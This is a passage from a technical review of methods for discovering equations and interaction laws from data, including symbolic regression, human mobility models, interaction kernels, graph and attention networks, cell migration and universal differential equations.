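As in Schmidt and Lipson's pendulum study, the program starts with random formulas and makes new ones from those that fit better. It mutates a formula's tree by replacing a node or a branch, and crosses two trees by swapping branches between them. After each round, it tunes the constants. Because a longer formula can nearly always fit better, the program keeps the most accurate formula of each length. These formulas form a Pareto front, a curve showing the trade-off between error and length. Other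 search methods exist, and some newer systems use language models to propose the formulas.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling human mobility models with symbolic regression*, applied this method to travel in China, England and the United States. Geographers have long described travel with a gravity model, in which the number of trips between two places rises with their populations and falls with the distance between them. Guo and colleagues simplified the search by taking the total number of people leaving each place as given and looking only for a formula for how they divide among destinations. This cut the standard gravity formula from nine nodes to five.

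Their program's three-node formulas typically included distance, and its five-node formulas added the size of the destination. In six of seven datasets, the best five-node formula was a gravity model in which trips fall off exponentially with distance. The seven-node formulas for commuting used a decay nobody had proposed before, roughly exp(−d^0.5) in England and exp(−d^0.42) in the United States, which reduced the error by 4.6% and 9.3% respectively. Longer formulas differed from dataset to dataset, and beyond about nine nodes even repeated runs on the same data produced different formulas.

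Guo and colleagues suggest an explanation for the new decay. A classic derivation shows that, in the most probable pattern of trips with a fixed total travel cost, the number of trips declines exponentially with the cost of each trip. If cost grows as a power of distance, the new formula follows. But any decay can be written as an exponential function of some cost, so the derivation could have been made to fit any formula the program found. To test the explanation, someone would have to measure travel costs separately and check whether they grow as d^0.42.

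The national formula also obscures a difference between commuting within regions and between them. Within each of four large US regions, which account for 97.5% of commuting, exponential decay with distance fit best. Between regions, a power of distance fit better, and some flows hardly declined with distance, perhaps because a few big cities attract people from everywhere.

### The Bayesian machine scientist

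A trade-off curve leaves the user to decide how much accuracy an extra symbol is worth. The Bayesian machine scientist, a program for symbolic regression, puts both on one scale, the description length. This is the amount of information it takes to write down the formula plus the data's deviations from it. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, give it as, apart from a constant,

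H = (N/2)·ln s² + ((k + 1)/2)·ln N − ln p

where N is the number of data points, s² the mean squared error, k the number of fitted constants, and p the probability of the formula before anyone has seen the data. The program calculates p from how often each operation occurs in a collection of existing equations, so unusual or lengthy combinations cost more. With 1,000 data points, each extra constant adds 3.5 to H. To pay for itself it has to reduce the mean squared error by at least 0.7%, and by more if it brings new operations with it.

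The program changes one part of a tree at a time. It always accepts a change that lowers H, and accepts one that raises H by Δ with probability e^(−Δ), which lets it escape local minima. It produces a collection of plausible formulas rather than a single best one.

Cabanas-Tirapu, Danús and colleagues (2025), in *Human mobility is well described by closed-form gravity-like models*, ran it on trips between US municipalities, estimated from mobile phone locations during two weeks of 2019. They gave it 1,000 flows from each of six states, along with the populations of the two places and the distance between them. It had to find one formula for all six states, but the constants could differ from state to state. They tested the formula on about 31,000 flows between municipalities that did not appear in the training data.

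The comparison models included gravity models and the radiation model, which is based on the number of people living closer to the origin than the destination is. They also included two machine-learning models with 39 inputs, such as roads, shops and schools. One was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the other was the neural network that Simini, Barlacchi and colleagues (2021) presented in *A Deep Gravity model for mobility flows generation*.

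Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues compared the models on four measures of accuracy in each of six states, making 24 comparisons. The formula with the shortest description length beat the neural network in 21 of them and the random forest in 13. The gravity and radiation models were never the most accurate. After the constants were refitted, the formulas also did significantly better than the random forest in six new states on three of the four measures.

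One of the two formulas they examine closely is the one whose predictions were nearest to the median of the whole collection:

T = A·[1 + B(mₒm_d + C·m_d + D)/d^α]^γ

Here T is the number of people travelling, mₒ and m_d are the populations of the origin and destination, d is the distance between them, and the other letters are constants. With the constants for New York, the equation gives about 4,800 travellers in one direction between two cities of 100,000 people that are 10 km apart, 400 at 50 km and 180 at 100 km.

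At very long distances the fraction approaches zero and T approaches A, which is 87 for New York. The formula therefore predicts at least 87 travellers between any two villages in the state, however small and far apart. This is probably because Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues dropped every pair of places with no recorded trips. Ordinary gravity models badly underestimate small flows in these data, sometimes predicting less than one person, and a minimum value helps the formula avoid such underestimates. Part of its advantage may therefore come from this selection of data, and it would probably do worse on data that included the zeros.

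The search also shows the risk of reading too much into one formula. Of 105 sampled formulas, 17% consisted purely of gravity-like terms, 70% combined them with other terms and 13% had none, yet they all predicted well. When the program received all 39 inputs, its best formula dropped population and used food outlets, shops and main roads instead. Its accuracy was about the same, because bigger towns have more of everything. As with the hares and lynx, we can't tell from the data whether people travel to other people or to restaurants.

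There is much stronger evidence that flows between two places rise with the size of both and fall with distance than there is for any particular formula. Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues argue that individual quirks cancel out when millions of people travel. If they are right, this general pattern is a good effective law.

Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues' formula uses a power of distance, whereas Guo and colleagues found exponential decay for US commuting. The two groups had different data and measured error differently. Guo and colleagues minimised the squared error in the number of people, which the largest flows dominate. Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues used the logarithm, so that a flow of 50 counted as much as one of 50,000. The choice of error measure can change which law the search finds.

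### Economies, epidemics and networks

Social scientists often have short records from many places, such as 30 years of data for each of 18 countries. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Quantitative and Formal Models in Social Science* (Balla, Huang and colleagues, 2023) adapts a program called OccamNet to such data. A neural network stores a probability for each possible formula, and the program samples some formulas and raises the probability of those that fit. It uses the same formula for every country but fits the constants separately for each. Users can penalise extra operations, extra constants and mismatched units, such as adding dollars to a number of workers.

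For citations among physics preprints from 1993 to 2003, the program found that the number of citations grew as the number of papers to the power 1.69, which closely matched an earlier estimate. At that rate, doubling the papers would multiply the citations by 3.2. Balla and colleagues also recovered the Lotka–Volterra equations from real data, and report that sharing a formula across successive waves of an epidemic improved the search for a model of infection. In economics, they worked with the 1928 data behind the Cobb–Douglas function, which relates output to labour and capital, and used data from 18 OECD countries to assess how widely the Solow–Swan model of economic growth applies.

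Nearly all of these are models that researchers already had. *Automating the practice of science* (2025) observes that most automated model discovery in the field as a whole has also rediscovered existing knowledge. Recovering a familiar formula from real data is also weaker evidence that a method works than recovering one from a simulation, because nobody knows whether the economy follows that formula.

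For networks, such as cities linked by travel, the number of variables quickly becomes too large for a direct search. In *Learning interpretable network dynamics via universal neural symbolic regression*, Hu, Cui and Yang (2025) reduced this number by assuming that every node follows the same equation of motion, with one term for the node itself and one for its interactions with other nodes. They fitted a neural network to each term, then used a transformer to convert both networks into formulas. The transformer had been trained on hundreds of millions of equations, so it could propose a formula in one pass.

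Hu and colleagues tested their method on six simulated systems, including epidemics, gene regulation and competing species. It recovered the equations more accurately than the other methods and took about 6.5 minutes on average, compared with about 12.9 for a search by mutation and selection. Sparse regression was faster, at 5.2 minutes, but its success depended heavily on the list of candidate terms. It did well when the list contained exactly the right terms, and worse when the list lacked them or included superfluous ones.

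They also applied the method to the worldwide spread of epidemics and to pedestrian movements, and presented the results as evidence that it works in practice. But the strong results on simulations don't necessarily carry over, because the simulated systems were built so that the neighbours' separate influences add up, which may not be true of real pedestrians.

### When noise hides the formula

A better search can't always find the true formula. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues generated data from known formulas, added random errors, and checked whether the true formula still had the shortest description length. With little noise, it always did. As the noise grew, shorter formulas began to have lower description lengths than the true one, and eventually the formula with the lowest was usually trivial, such as a constant.

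They estimated where this happens by setting the description length of the true formula equal to that of a constant. If v is the variance of the true formula's output, s² the variance of the noise, and L the extra cost of writing down the true formula, the two are equal when

N·ln(1 + v/s²) = 2L + (k − 1)·ln N

For a formula with three constants and L = 10, the limit with 100 data points comes when the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.7 times that of the signal. With 400 points, it comes at about 3.5 times. For any finite noise, enough data would reveal the formula.

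This is an upper limit, because other wrong formulas can fit better than the true one at noise levels well below the point where the constant does. In one of the paper's examples, with 100 points, some datasets favoured a wrong formula at less than a third of the noise level at which nearly all of them did. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and the inputs are exact, which is rarely true of data from tracked animals. The claim that no method can find the formula covers only methods that rely on the data alone, so a researcher with good independent reasons to expect a certain formula may still be right.

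Above the limit, the wrong formulas still predicted new data about as well as the noise allowed. Guo and colleagues saw something similar when they simulated trips from the radiation model and added noise. In 25 cases their program returned a different formula of the same length, and 24 of those formulas had a lower error than the true one.

### What the user has to choose

The most important choice is the list of candidate terms or, in symbolic regression, the set of allowed variables and operations. If a necessary term is missing, the errors usually show a pattern when plotted against the state variables. The coefficients also shift with the range of the data. If predation really follows xy/(1 + x) and the list contains only xy, the fitted coefficient will be about 0.5 in valleys with 1,000 hares (x = 1) and about 0.25 in valleys with 3,000 (x = 3).

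When the list of candidate terms is too long, small changes in the data can change which terms are selected. *Ensemble-SINDy* (2022) deals with this by refitting the equation to many random resamples of the data. A term that appears in nearly all of the refitted equations is unlikely to be there because of noise. If crowding appears in half the equations and predation in the other half, the two terms are substitutes for each other. It is sensible to start with low powers and add more complicated terms only if the errors show that they are needed.

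Users should not rely on a single value for the length penalty, or for the threshold in SINDy. Brunton and colleagues recommend trying a range of thresholds and plotting the error on held-out data against the number of terms. The plot often has an elbow, where removing one more term sharply increases the error, and the equation just before that jump is the natural choice. If the error rises smoothly instead, the list of candidate terms probably can't form a short equation for the system, and the equation the user picks will depend heavily on the penalty.

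A symbolic search also needs a stopping point, since the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length. The simplest check is to run the search several times from different random starts. If the runs return different formulas and one scores clearly better, the others stopped too early. If the scores are nearly equal, a longer search won't distinguish the formulas, and the user needs different data.

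## Learning the interaction between individuals as a function

Sparse and symbolic regression both require the user to decide in advance what a formula may contain. An alternative is to learn the interaction term as a curve or surface of any shape, then optionally look for a formula that describes it. The user must still choose which variables the interaction can depend on, and this choice matters as much as the choice of candidate terms in regression.

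### Interaction kernels

The simplest assumption is that the pull between two individuals depends only on the distance r between them. The whole interaction is then a single curve φ(r), the interaction kernel. Lu, Maggioni and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric inference of interaction laws in systems of agents from trajectory data*, start from the equation

dxᵢ/dt = (1/N) Σⱼ φ(rᵢⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where N is the number of agents. Agent i moves towards agent j if φ is positive at that distance and away from it if φ is negative. The agents can be particles, animals or people, and x can be an opinion as well as a place. This basic version has no self term and no noise.

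φ can't be observed directly because each agent's velocity combines the effects of all the others. To estimate it, Lu and colleagues divide the range of distances into short intervals and approximate φ with a straight line on each, so its values at the endpoints determine the whole curve. The predicted velocities are weighted sums of these values, and ordinary least squares finds the values that bring the predictions closest to the measured velocities. This is much like the first step of SINDy, except that the candidate terms are short pieces of curve instead of x² or xy.

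Sometimes many kernels fit the data equally well. Suppose every recording shows four agents at the corners of a square with 10 cm sides, so the diagonals are about 14 cm. The pulls on each agent from the two adjacent corners add up to a pull along the diagonal, in the same direction as the pull from the opposite corner. The velocities therefore depend only on φ(10) + φ(14), so a kernel that is 1 at 10 cm and 0 at 14 cm gives exactly the same motion as one that is 0 at 10 cm and 1 at 14 cm.

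Lu and colleagues rule this out with what they call the coercivity condition. There must be a constant c > 0 such that, for every candidate curve φ,

c · average of [φ(r)·r]² ≤ average of |(1/N) Σⱼ φ(rᵢⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ)|²

The left side measures the size of the curve and the right side measures the size of the velocities it produces, so the condition rules out any nonzero curve whose pulls always cancel. If two curves predicted the same velocities, their difference would produce no velocity, so by the condition it must be zero. The square violates the condition because a curve with value 1 at 10 cm and −1 at 14 cm produces no movement there.

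They proved that the condition holds when the agents are interchangeable and their positions at a single moment follow a normal distribution. In simulations it held much more widely, and they conjecture that it usually holds, "but not always". The constant c also limits how strongly small errors in the data can change the least-squares solution. If tiny changes in the data alter the curve a lot, c may be close to zero.

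If the condition holds, the error in the curve shrinks in proportion to

(ln M / M)^(s/(2s+1))

where M is the number of independent runs and s describes how smooth the true curve is. For s = 2 the exponent is 0.4, so halving the error takes roughly six times as many runs. The number of agents doesn't appear in this rate. A method that treated the velocities as a function of everyone's position would need two variables per agent on a flat surface, and Lu and colleagues consider that hopeless from about 20 variables, or ten agents. The kernel has one variable however large the group is. Extra agents could still do harm by making c smaller, but for interchangeable agents Lu and colleagues show that it need not shrink.

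One test used seven simulated particles that repel each other strongly at short range and attract each other at long range. The learned kernel had an error of about 7% and accurately predicted the motion of 28 particles. But one long run was not enough, however many times it was sampled, because the particles soon settled into a fixed pattern and the distances between them stopped changing. For the same reason, many short clips of a shoal of fish with different starting positions may be more useful than an hour of video of a shoal that holds its formation.

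The guarantee covers only the distances that occur in the data, weighted by how often they occur. If two fish are rarely less than 1 cm apart, the estimated kernel is close to guesswork below 1 cm, so any plot of a kernel should include a histogram of the observed distances.

Lu and colleagues extended the method to accelerations, to alignment, and to groups of several known types, such as predators and prey. They used a separate kernel for each ordered pair of types, so prey can flee from a predator that chases them. They tested the method only on simulations in which each kernel really did depend only on distance. A pedestrian who responds to people ahead and ignores those behind breaks that assumption, and the fit would average the two responses.

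### Records without identities, and single snapshots

Kernel learning requires velocities, so each individual must be matched from one frame to the next. Crowd data often lack identities for privacy reasons, and cells may look too alike to track. In *Learning interacting particle systems from unlabeled data*, Wei and Lu (2026) avoid this matching by working with energy, which depends on the individuals' positions but not their identities.

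The idea is easiest to see with a single particle sliding down a slope without noise, so that dx/dt = −V′(x), where V is its unknown energy. For any guess U, calculate

½ ∫ U′(x)² dt + U(end) − U(start)

The change in U along the path is −∫ U′V′ dt, so the whole expression equals ½ ∫ (U′ − V′)² dt minus a constant that doesn't depend on the guess. This expression is smallest when U has the same slope as V everywhere the particle went. For a group, Wei and Lu add the energies of all the pairs, along with a correction that depends on the strength of the noise.

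In return, they have to assume that every force is the slope of an energy and that both individuals in a pair share the same interaction energy. Influence then has to be mutual, which it often isn't among animals. The energies also depend only on position, which rules out alignment. When frames were far apart in time, the method did better on simulated data from six models than first matching individuals between frames.

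Hao, Maggioni and Zhong (2026), in *Learning Interaction Kernels from Collective Steady States*, go further and use only snapshots of groups that have settled down. If nobody is moving and nothing outside the group acts on it, the pulls on each agent must balance:

Σⱼ φ(rᵢⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ) = 0

Any multiple of a solution, including its negative, is also a solution. The snapshots can therefore at best determine the shape of the kernel, but not its strength or whether the agents attract or repel each other at a given distance. To find the sign, Hao and colleagues assume that the group has settled at a minimum of its energy, so moving the agents slightly must raise the energy. To find the strength, they need some of the starting positions and the time the group took to settle, since doubling the strength halves that time.

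Some interactions cannot be recovered from the data. When a whole flock flies at one velocity, the alignment kernel is multiplied by velocity differences of zero, so any kernel fits. Similarly, when everyone in a debate has reached the same opinion, there are no distances between opinions from which to learn the interaction. Hao and colleagues report good results on nine kinds of simulated system, but in a real shoal, a current or a tank wall could also be holding the fish in place, and its effect would be wrongly attributed to the neighbours in the balance equation.

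### Graph networks and their messages

Distance is often too little to describe an interaction. A graph network allows the influence of one individual on another to depend on anything recorded about the two of them. The individuals are the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins each pair that may interact. The model consists of two neural networks:

1. The edge model takes the states of a receiver i and a neighbour j and returns a short list of numbers, the message eᵢⱼ. Nothing is communicated in the ordinary sense; the message is an intermediate result of the calculation.
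2. The program adds up all the messages for each receiver.
3. The node model takes the receiver's own state and the summed message, and predicts its acceleration.

The edge model resembles the interaction term G in the general equation of motion, and the sum resembles Σⱼ. But training only rewards accurate accelerations, so the messages could be anything that helps the node model. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) gives an argument for when the messages must correspond to forces, and *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) restates it step by step. Let A be the node model and fⱼ the true force from neighbour j, ignoring mass.

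Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. With several neighbours, A(Σ eⱼ) = Σ fⱼ, because true forces add. With a single neighbour, A(eⱼ) = fⱼ. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

A(Σ eⱼ) = Σ A(eⱼ)

So applying A to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding, which for a continuous function means that A is linear. It can only stretch, rotate or shear the messages. If a message has as many components as the force, and A doesn't squash different messages together, A can be reversed:

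eⱼ = A⁻¹fⱼ

The messages are then the true forces in different coordinates. This doesn't follow when each message has 100 components, because many different messages can lead to the same force.

Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulated particles joined by springs, carrying charges, or attracting each other with a force proportional to 1/r or 1/r². With 100 components and no restrictions, the true forces accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the two or three most variable components. With only as many components as there were dimensions of space, they accounted for at least 95% in every case. Yet the two networks predicted new accelerations about equally well.

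They also tried keeping 100 components and adding an L1 penalty, which penalises large messages and so pushes unnecessary components towards zero. This worked for the springs and the two attractive forces, where the R squared between the messages and the force was at least 0.977. For charged particles in three dimensions, the penalised network had the lowest prediction error of all, but the R squared was 0.002.

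### What animals and people can break

Each step of the derivation uses an assumption that holds for simulated particles and may not hold for a shoal or a crowd.

- Influences add. If a fish takes an average over its neighbours, a second neighbour beside the first changes little, whereas in a sum it doubles the effect. A graph network can still compute an average: each message carries a weight and a weighted pull, and the node model divides one total by the other. Its predictions will be good, but neither component is a force.
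- The network has seen different numbers of neighbours. If every fish in the data has exactly 99, the network can put a 99th of the self term into each message and predict just as well. Recordings of groups of different sizes, including fish on their own, prevent this.
- The recorded states are complete. As in any other fit, the effect of a missing variable can pass for an influence between neighbours.
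- The same function describes everyone. This holds for the particles once mass and charge are inputs, but it may not hold for zebrafish.

The derivation also allows A to differ for each state of the receiver, which leaves the messages ambiguous even for particles. Tan and colleagues found that their formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces lacked the receiver's mass, because the edge model had learned accelerations instead of forces and the node model had passed them on. An edge model that learned forces, with a node model that divided them by the mass, would make identical predictions. In a fish, the corresponding unknown is how readily it responds, which may vary with its speed. Plotting the output of the whole network for one neighbour is therefore safer than comparing the raw messages received by slow and fast fish, provided that the data include fish with one neighbour.

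*Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions* (Allier, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) shows a way to handle individual differences. The researchers simulated 1,000 neurons of four types and gave each neuron two adjustable numbers, which the program learned along with the network. The numbers formed four tight clusters that matched the true types, and the network recovered the connection strengths with an R squared of 1.00. When the researchers made all neurons share the same numbers, R squared fell to 0.92 and predictions over longer periods became much worse. The simulation had no noise and 100,000 time points, although about 20,000 would have been enough. Few animal studies have records that long for every individual.

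### Turning messages into formulas

A fitted edge model is still a neural network, so Cranmer and colleagues searched for a short formula that reproduces its output. They recorded the inputs and messages for 5,000 pairs of particles and ran symbolic regression on the most variable component of the message. They could then replace the network with the formula and refit the formula's constants to the original data.

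Distillation makes the search for formulas far easier because the network has already separated the message function from the node model. If each has a billion candidate formulas, searching for them separately means considering two billion formulas instead of 10¹⁸ combinations.

For springs in two dimensions, the search returned

e₁ ≈ 1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles. Apart from rounding and the small constant, this is (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The force of a spring with a natural length of 1 has components Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r), up to a constant factor, so the message is a mixture of the two, as the derivation predicts. The leftover constant does no harm because the node model can subtract it.

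Tan and colleagues built this procedure into a software package, SymTorch, and added a way to choose the number of components. The program starts with 100 and gradually removes those that vary least. They tested four force laws with two message components each, for eight cases in total. This pruning recovered the correct form of the law in all eight, though sometimes with a small extra constant or a direction missing. Fixing the number of components at two from the start also recovered the form in all eight, while the L1 penalty recovered it in six and training with no restriction in four.

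A formula extracted from a neural network can predict unfamiliar data better than the network itself. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the density around each clump of dark matter in a simulation, leaving the densest 20% or so out of the training data. The network's average error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the excluded clumps, while the error of the formula they extracted from it rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula was new to cosmologists, so this kind of success does not require knowing the answer in advance. However, it relates densities and masses at one moment, and it improves prediction without identifying a new force.

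### A network for a shoal of zebrafish

*Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish*, by Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2019), is the best-known study to apply a network with readable parts to real animals. They filmed groups of 60, 80 and 100 young zebrafish and tried to predict only whether a given fish would have turned left or right one second later.

They first built a model without trying to make it interpretable. One network computed a vector of 128 numbers for each of the 25 nearest neighbours, and a second network used the sum of these vectors to predict which way the fish would turn. On new video, the model predicted the correct side for 85.6% of turns between 20° and 160°, compared with 60% for a model that used only the fish's own motion.

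They then replaced it with an attention network, which separates what a neighbour's presence suggests from how much that neighbour counts:

z = Σⱼ Πⱼ Wⱼ / Σⱼ Wⱼ

The pair function Π gives the evidence from neighbour j for a right turn, and is negative if it favours a left turn. W is the neighbour's weight, which is always positive. The probability of a right turn is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the average of Π over the neighbours, weighted by W. For example, if one neighbour has Π = 2 and W = 3, and another has Π = −1 and W = 1, then z = (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25, and the probability that the fish turns right is 78%.

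The pair function has six inputs: the fish's speed and sideways acceleration, and the two components each of the neighbour's relative position and velocity. The weight has four inputs: the fish's speed, the neighbour's speed and the two coordinates of the neighbour's position. Heras and colleagues also built in mirror symmetry, so that a neighbour on the right has the same weight as its mirror image on the left and the opposite effect on the turn. Despite these restrictions, the accuracy fell only to between 85.1% and 85.3%. This is good evidence that a weighted average of pairwise effects can predict turns about as well as the less restricted network.

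As a control, Heras and colleagues trained the attention network on data in which they had shuffled the neighbours' trajectories, and it still reached 70.3%. They take the gap between this and the original network's 85% to mean that the original mostly captured real interactions. But 70% is well above the 60% for a fish's own motion, even though the shuffled neighbours weren't swimming with the fish at the time. The positions of fish from the same tank probably show where the walls are, so part of what looks like social information is about the tank.

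Six inputs are still too many for one graph, so Heras and colleagues fixed four at a time and drew a coloured map over the other two. They then divided the space around the fish by the turn the model predicted. They called the effect alignment where the turn switched between left and right depending on the neighbour's heading, attraction where the fish turned towards the neighbour whatever its heading, and repulsion where it turned away whatever the heading.

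When the fish swam at the median speed, about three body lengths per second, the regions of attraction, repulsion and alignment depended strongly on the neighbour's speed. Attraction occurred mainly six to eight body lengths to the side, extending towards the back, and its region was smaller for faster neighbours. Pure repulsion appeared only for close neighbours slower than the median. Alignment covered a larger area for faster neighbours, and was strongest two to five body lengths behind the fish and three to five to its sides. At many positions the response was mixed, such as alignment with a bias away from the neighbour. A kernel that depends only on distance would have averaged these effects of direction and speed into one curve.

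In another region of the map, where the neighbour was five to seven body lengths behind, the fish seemed to turn the opposite way from it. This region also appeared in the shuffled data, where the others were not clearly visible, and Heras and colleagues concluded that it probably came from the walls. Without the shuffled control, it could easily have been reported as a fourth rule of shoaling.

The weights were higher for neighbours that were close, on a collision course, or moving fast in front or to the side. Typically 8 to 22 neighbours had an influence, and 1 to 10 of them were more important. The method also recovered the rule and the number of interacting neighbours from simulated fish that turned away from close neighbours, aligned with those at medium range and approached distant ones.

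The network learned a rule that predicts which way a fish will turn. The rule doesn't give the size of the turn or any change in speed, so it is not a full equation of motion, and simulating a shoal with it requires further assumptions. Including earlier positions improved the accuracy, so the six inputs don't fully describe the state of a pair. "Alignment" here refers to a pattern in the predictions, and researchers disagree about whether fish actively match their neighbours' headings. Another approach expands the interaction into separate terms for pairs, triples and larger sets.

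### Pairs of colliding cells

With cells, researchers can simplify the system itself. In *Learning the dynamics of cell-cell interactions in confined cell migration*, Brückner, Arlt and colleagues (2020) confined pairs of human breast cells to a dumbbell-shaped patch, two square islands joined by a narrow bridge. The cells repeatedly crossed the bridge and collided. The researchers tracked 155 pairs of a non-cancerous type for a total of 3,200 hours and 90 pairs of a cancerous type for 2,700 hours. After a collision, the non-cancerous cells mostly turned back, while the cancerous cells mostly slid past each other.

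Brückner and colleagues first estimated how a cell accelerates when the other is more than 25 µm away, and subtracted this from its acceleration when the two were close. They plotted the remainder against the difference in position and the difference in velocity, and the plots suggested an equation with two interaction terms:

dv/dt = F(x, v) + f(|Δx|)Δx + γ(|Δx|)Δv + noise

Δx and Δv are the cell's position and velocity minus those of the other cell. A positive f means repulsion and a negative f means attraction. A negative γ is friction, which reduces the difference in velocity. Like the kernels above, f and γ are free curves. The team fitted them jointly with F, using underdamped Langevin inference, which corrects for the noise and tracking errors.

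The non-cancerous cells showed repulsion and friction. The cancerous cells showed attraction at short range and a positive γ, which means that two cells' relative speed increases as they pass each other. Brückner and colleagues call this anti-friction. The attraction would have been hard to guess from the cells' positions, because cancerous pairs also spent most of their time on opposite islands.

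The study is unusually well checked. The fit used only velocities and accelerations over short times, but simulations of the equation reproduced how long cells stayed on their islands, how their positions were correlated over hours, and the proportions of reversing, sliding and following. The simulations failed when either interaction term was left out. The fitted self term F also resembled the one the group had measured earlier in isolated cells, so the fit had not shifted the self term into the interaction.

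In the strongest check, Brückner and colleagues applied the interaction learned from pairs on the dumbbell to cells on a straight track. They added it to the self term learned from single cancerous cells on the track and correctly predicted the outcomes of collisions there. This success would not be expected if the learned interaction only described behaviour on the dumbbell.

They specify that the equation describes accelerations, not mechanical forces. It is an effective law for a pair of cells, and what produces anti-friction inside the cells remains unknown. One candidate is E-cadherin, a protein that sticks cells together. The cancerous cells make less of it, and earlier experiments had shown that cells with reduced E-cadherin tend to slide past each other instead of reversing. By varying f and γ in simulations, the team found that repulsion with friction mostly leads to reversals, anti-friction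 to sliding, and attraction with friction to following. Experimenters could therefore change the amount of E-cadherin and measure whether γ changes sign.

### Mixed populations of cells

A wound or a tumour contains many cells that may follow different rules, and researchers cannot isolate each pair on its own patch. Messenger and colleagues learn a separate equation for every cell and allow each force to depend on direction as well as distance, so a cell can respond differently to neighbours ahead of it than to those behind or beside it. To keep the problem manageable, they allow only three patterns. The force can be independent of θ, the angle between the cell's motion and the direction to the neighbour, or it can depend on cos θ, which distinguishes front from back, or on cos 2θ, which distinguishes front and back from the sides.

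A single track contains little information, so the sorting has several steps. If another cell's equation predicts a cell's movements better than its own does, the program uses that equation for the cell instead. It then groups the equations by which forces they contain and averages those in the largest group. Next it simulates each cell with the averaged equation, taking the movements of all the other cells from the data. The cells whose movements the averaged equation predicts well form the first class. The program removes them and repeats the process with the rest.

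Messenger and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial populations with one, two or three classes, and report that it sorted the cells correctly and found accurate equations. However, the artificial cells obeyed the restrictions built into the method, some of which are questionable for real cells. The method requires repulsion at very short distances and attraction at long ones. It also forbids the alignment force from increasing differences in velocity, which the paper describes as unphysical. Brückner and colleagues found this effect, anti-friction, in cancerous cells. The method could not have found it there, and would have had to account for the sliding in some other way.

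It also does not let cells propel themselves, so all sustained movement must come from interactions, but single cells on the dumbbell and the track migrate on their own. Anyone using the method should refit with each restriction removed and check whether the forbidden sign appears.

### Choosing between them

| Method | Data in the study | Fixed in advance | What the user can read |
|---|---|---|---|
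| Distance kernel, Lu and colleagues | Many simulated runs with velocities | Only distance matters; pulls add | One curve per pair of types |
| Kernel without identities, Wei and Lu | Simulated snapshots at successive times | Forces come from energies and are mutual; noise strength | Energy as a function of position |
| Kernel from groups at rest, Hao and colleagues | Single simulated snapshots | Pulls balance; energy is at a minimum | Shape of the curve; strength only with settling times |
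| Graph network, Cranmer and colleagues | 10,000 simulated runs per dataset | Messages add; few message components | A formula, if distillation succeeds |
| Attention network, Heras and colleagues | Video of 60 to 100 fish | Weighted average of pair effects; mirror symmetry | Maps of two functions |
| Cell-pair equation, Brückner and colleagues | 5,900 hours of real cell pairs | One cohesion and one friction term, dependent on distance | Two curves |
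| Equation per cell, Messenger and colleagues | One artificial track per cell | Signs of forces; three patterns of direction | An equation for each class |

Kernels need the least data and are the easiest to interpret, and a researcher can draw error bars around the fitted curve. They are a sensible first fit even when the interaction probably depends on more than distance. The researcher can then add direction or speed, keeping each new variable only if it improves predictions for groups left out of the fit. A graph or attention network justifies the extra data it needs when new variables keep improving predictions and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding them.

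Users of any method should list the results it could not have produced. A kernel that depends only on distance can't reveal a blind spot behind a fish, a mutual energy can't reveal a leader, and a model with a sign fixed in advance can't reveal anti-friction. If biologists or sociologists consider one of these results plausible, the fit is not evidence against it.

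## When the data cannot single out one interaction term

A learned interaction term is weak evidence about a system if a different term would have fitted the data equally well. For kernels that depend only on distance, the coercivity condition rules out such alternatives. The risk is greater in models that combine known terms with a neural network, because the network can fit part of the behavior that the known terms were supposed to describe.

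### A network inside an equation

A universal differential equation is a differential equation with known terms in which one unknown term is a neural network. Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, coined the name and illustrated the idea with predators and prey. They simulated the equations

dx/dt = 1.3x − 0.9xy

dy/dt = 0.8xy − 1.8y

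where x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. They then treated the effect of each species on the other as unknown:

dx/dt = 1.3x + U₁(x, y)

dy/dt = −θy + U₂(x, y)

U₁ and U₂ are the two outputs of a small neural network, and θ is the predators' death rate, which the program also had to learn.

To fit such a model, the program solves the equations forward in time and adjusts θ and the weights until the solution matches the measurements. It doesn't differentiate the data, so the measurements can be sparse. Rackauckas and colleagues used 61 measurements of the prey and only six of the predators, with 1% noise. When they ran sparse regression on the fitted network's output, the regression kept only the product xy, with coefficients of about 0.92 and 0.81 instead of the true 0.9 and 0.8. When they applied sparse regression directly to the predator counts, interpolated in four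 different ways, none of the four resulting formulas contained xy, and one left out the prey altogether.

The method was less reliable over many runs. In an easier version, with both species measured 31 times and the birth and death rates known, they ran the procedure 500 times at noise levels from 0.1% to 5%. It found the correct terms in only about half of the runs. Most of the failed runs they plotted looked like good fits.

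Strouwen (2026), in *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics*, used the same predator–prey system but sampled plausible formulas instead of selecting a single best one. Of ten formulas for the missing prey term, eight were equivalent to −xy and one was −(0.89xy + 0.20). The tenth, 1.5 − 1.16x − 1.25y, has no xy term. It roughly matches the true term when both populations are near 1.3 or 1.4, but is badly wrong when either is close to zero.

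### When a function is identifiable

*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) extends the concept of identifiability from constants to whole functions. An unknown function is structurally identifiable if no other function could have produced the same observations, even with unlimited and perfect measurements. It is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data that researchers have confine it to a narrow range.

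More data or a better camera can solve a practical problem, but solving a structural one requires measuring a different quantity or adding an assumption. Some structural problems are mild. For example, if dX/dt = f(X)², perfect data determine the size of f everywhere but not its sign.

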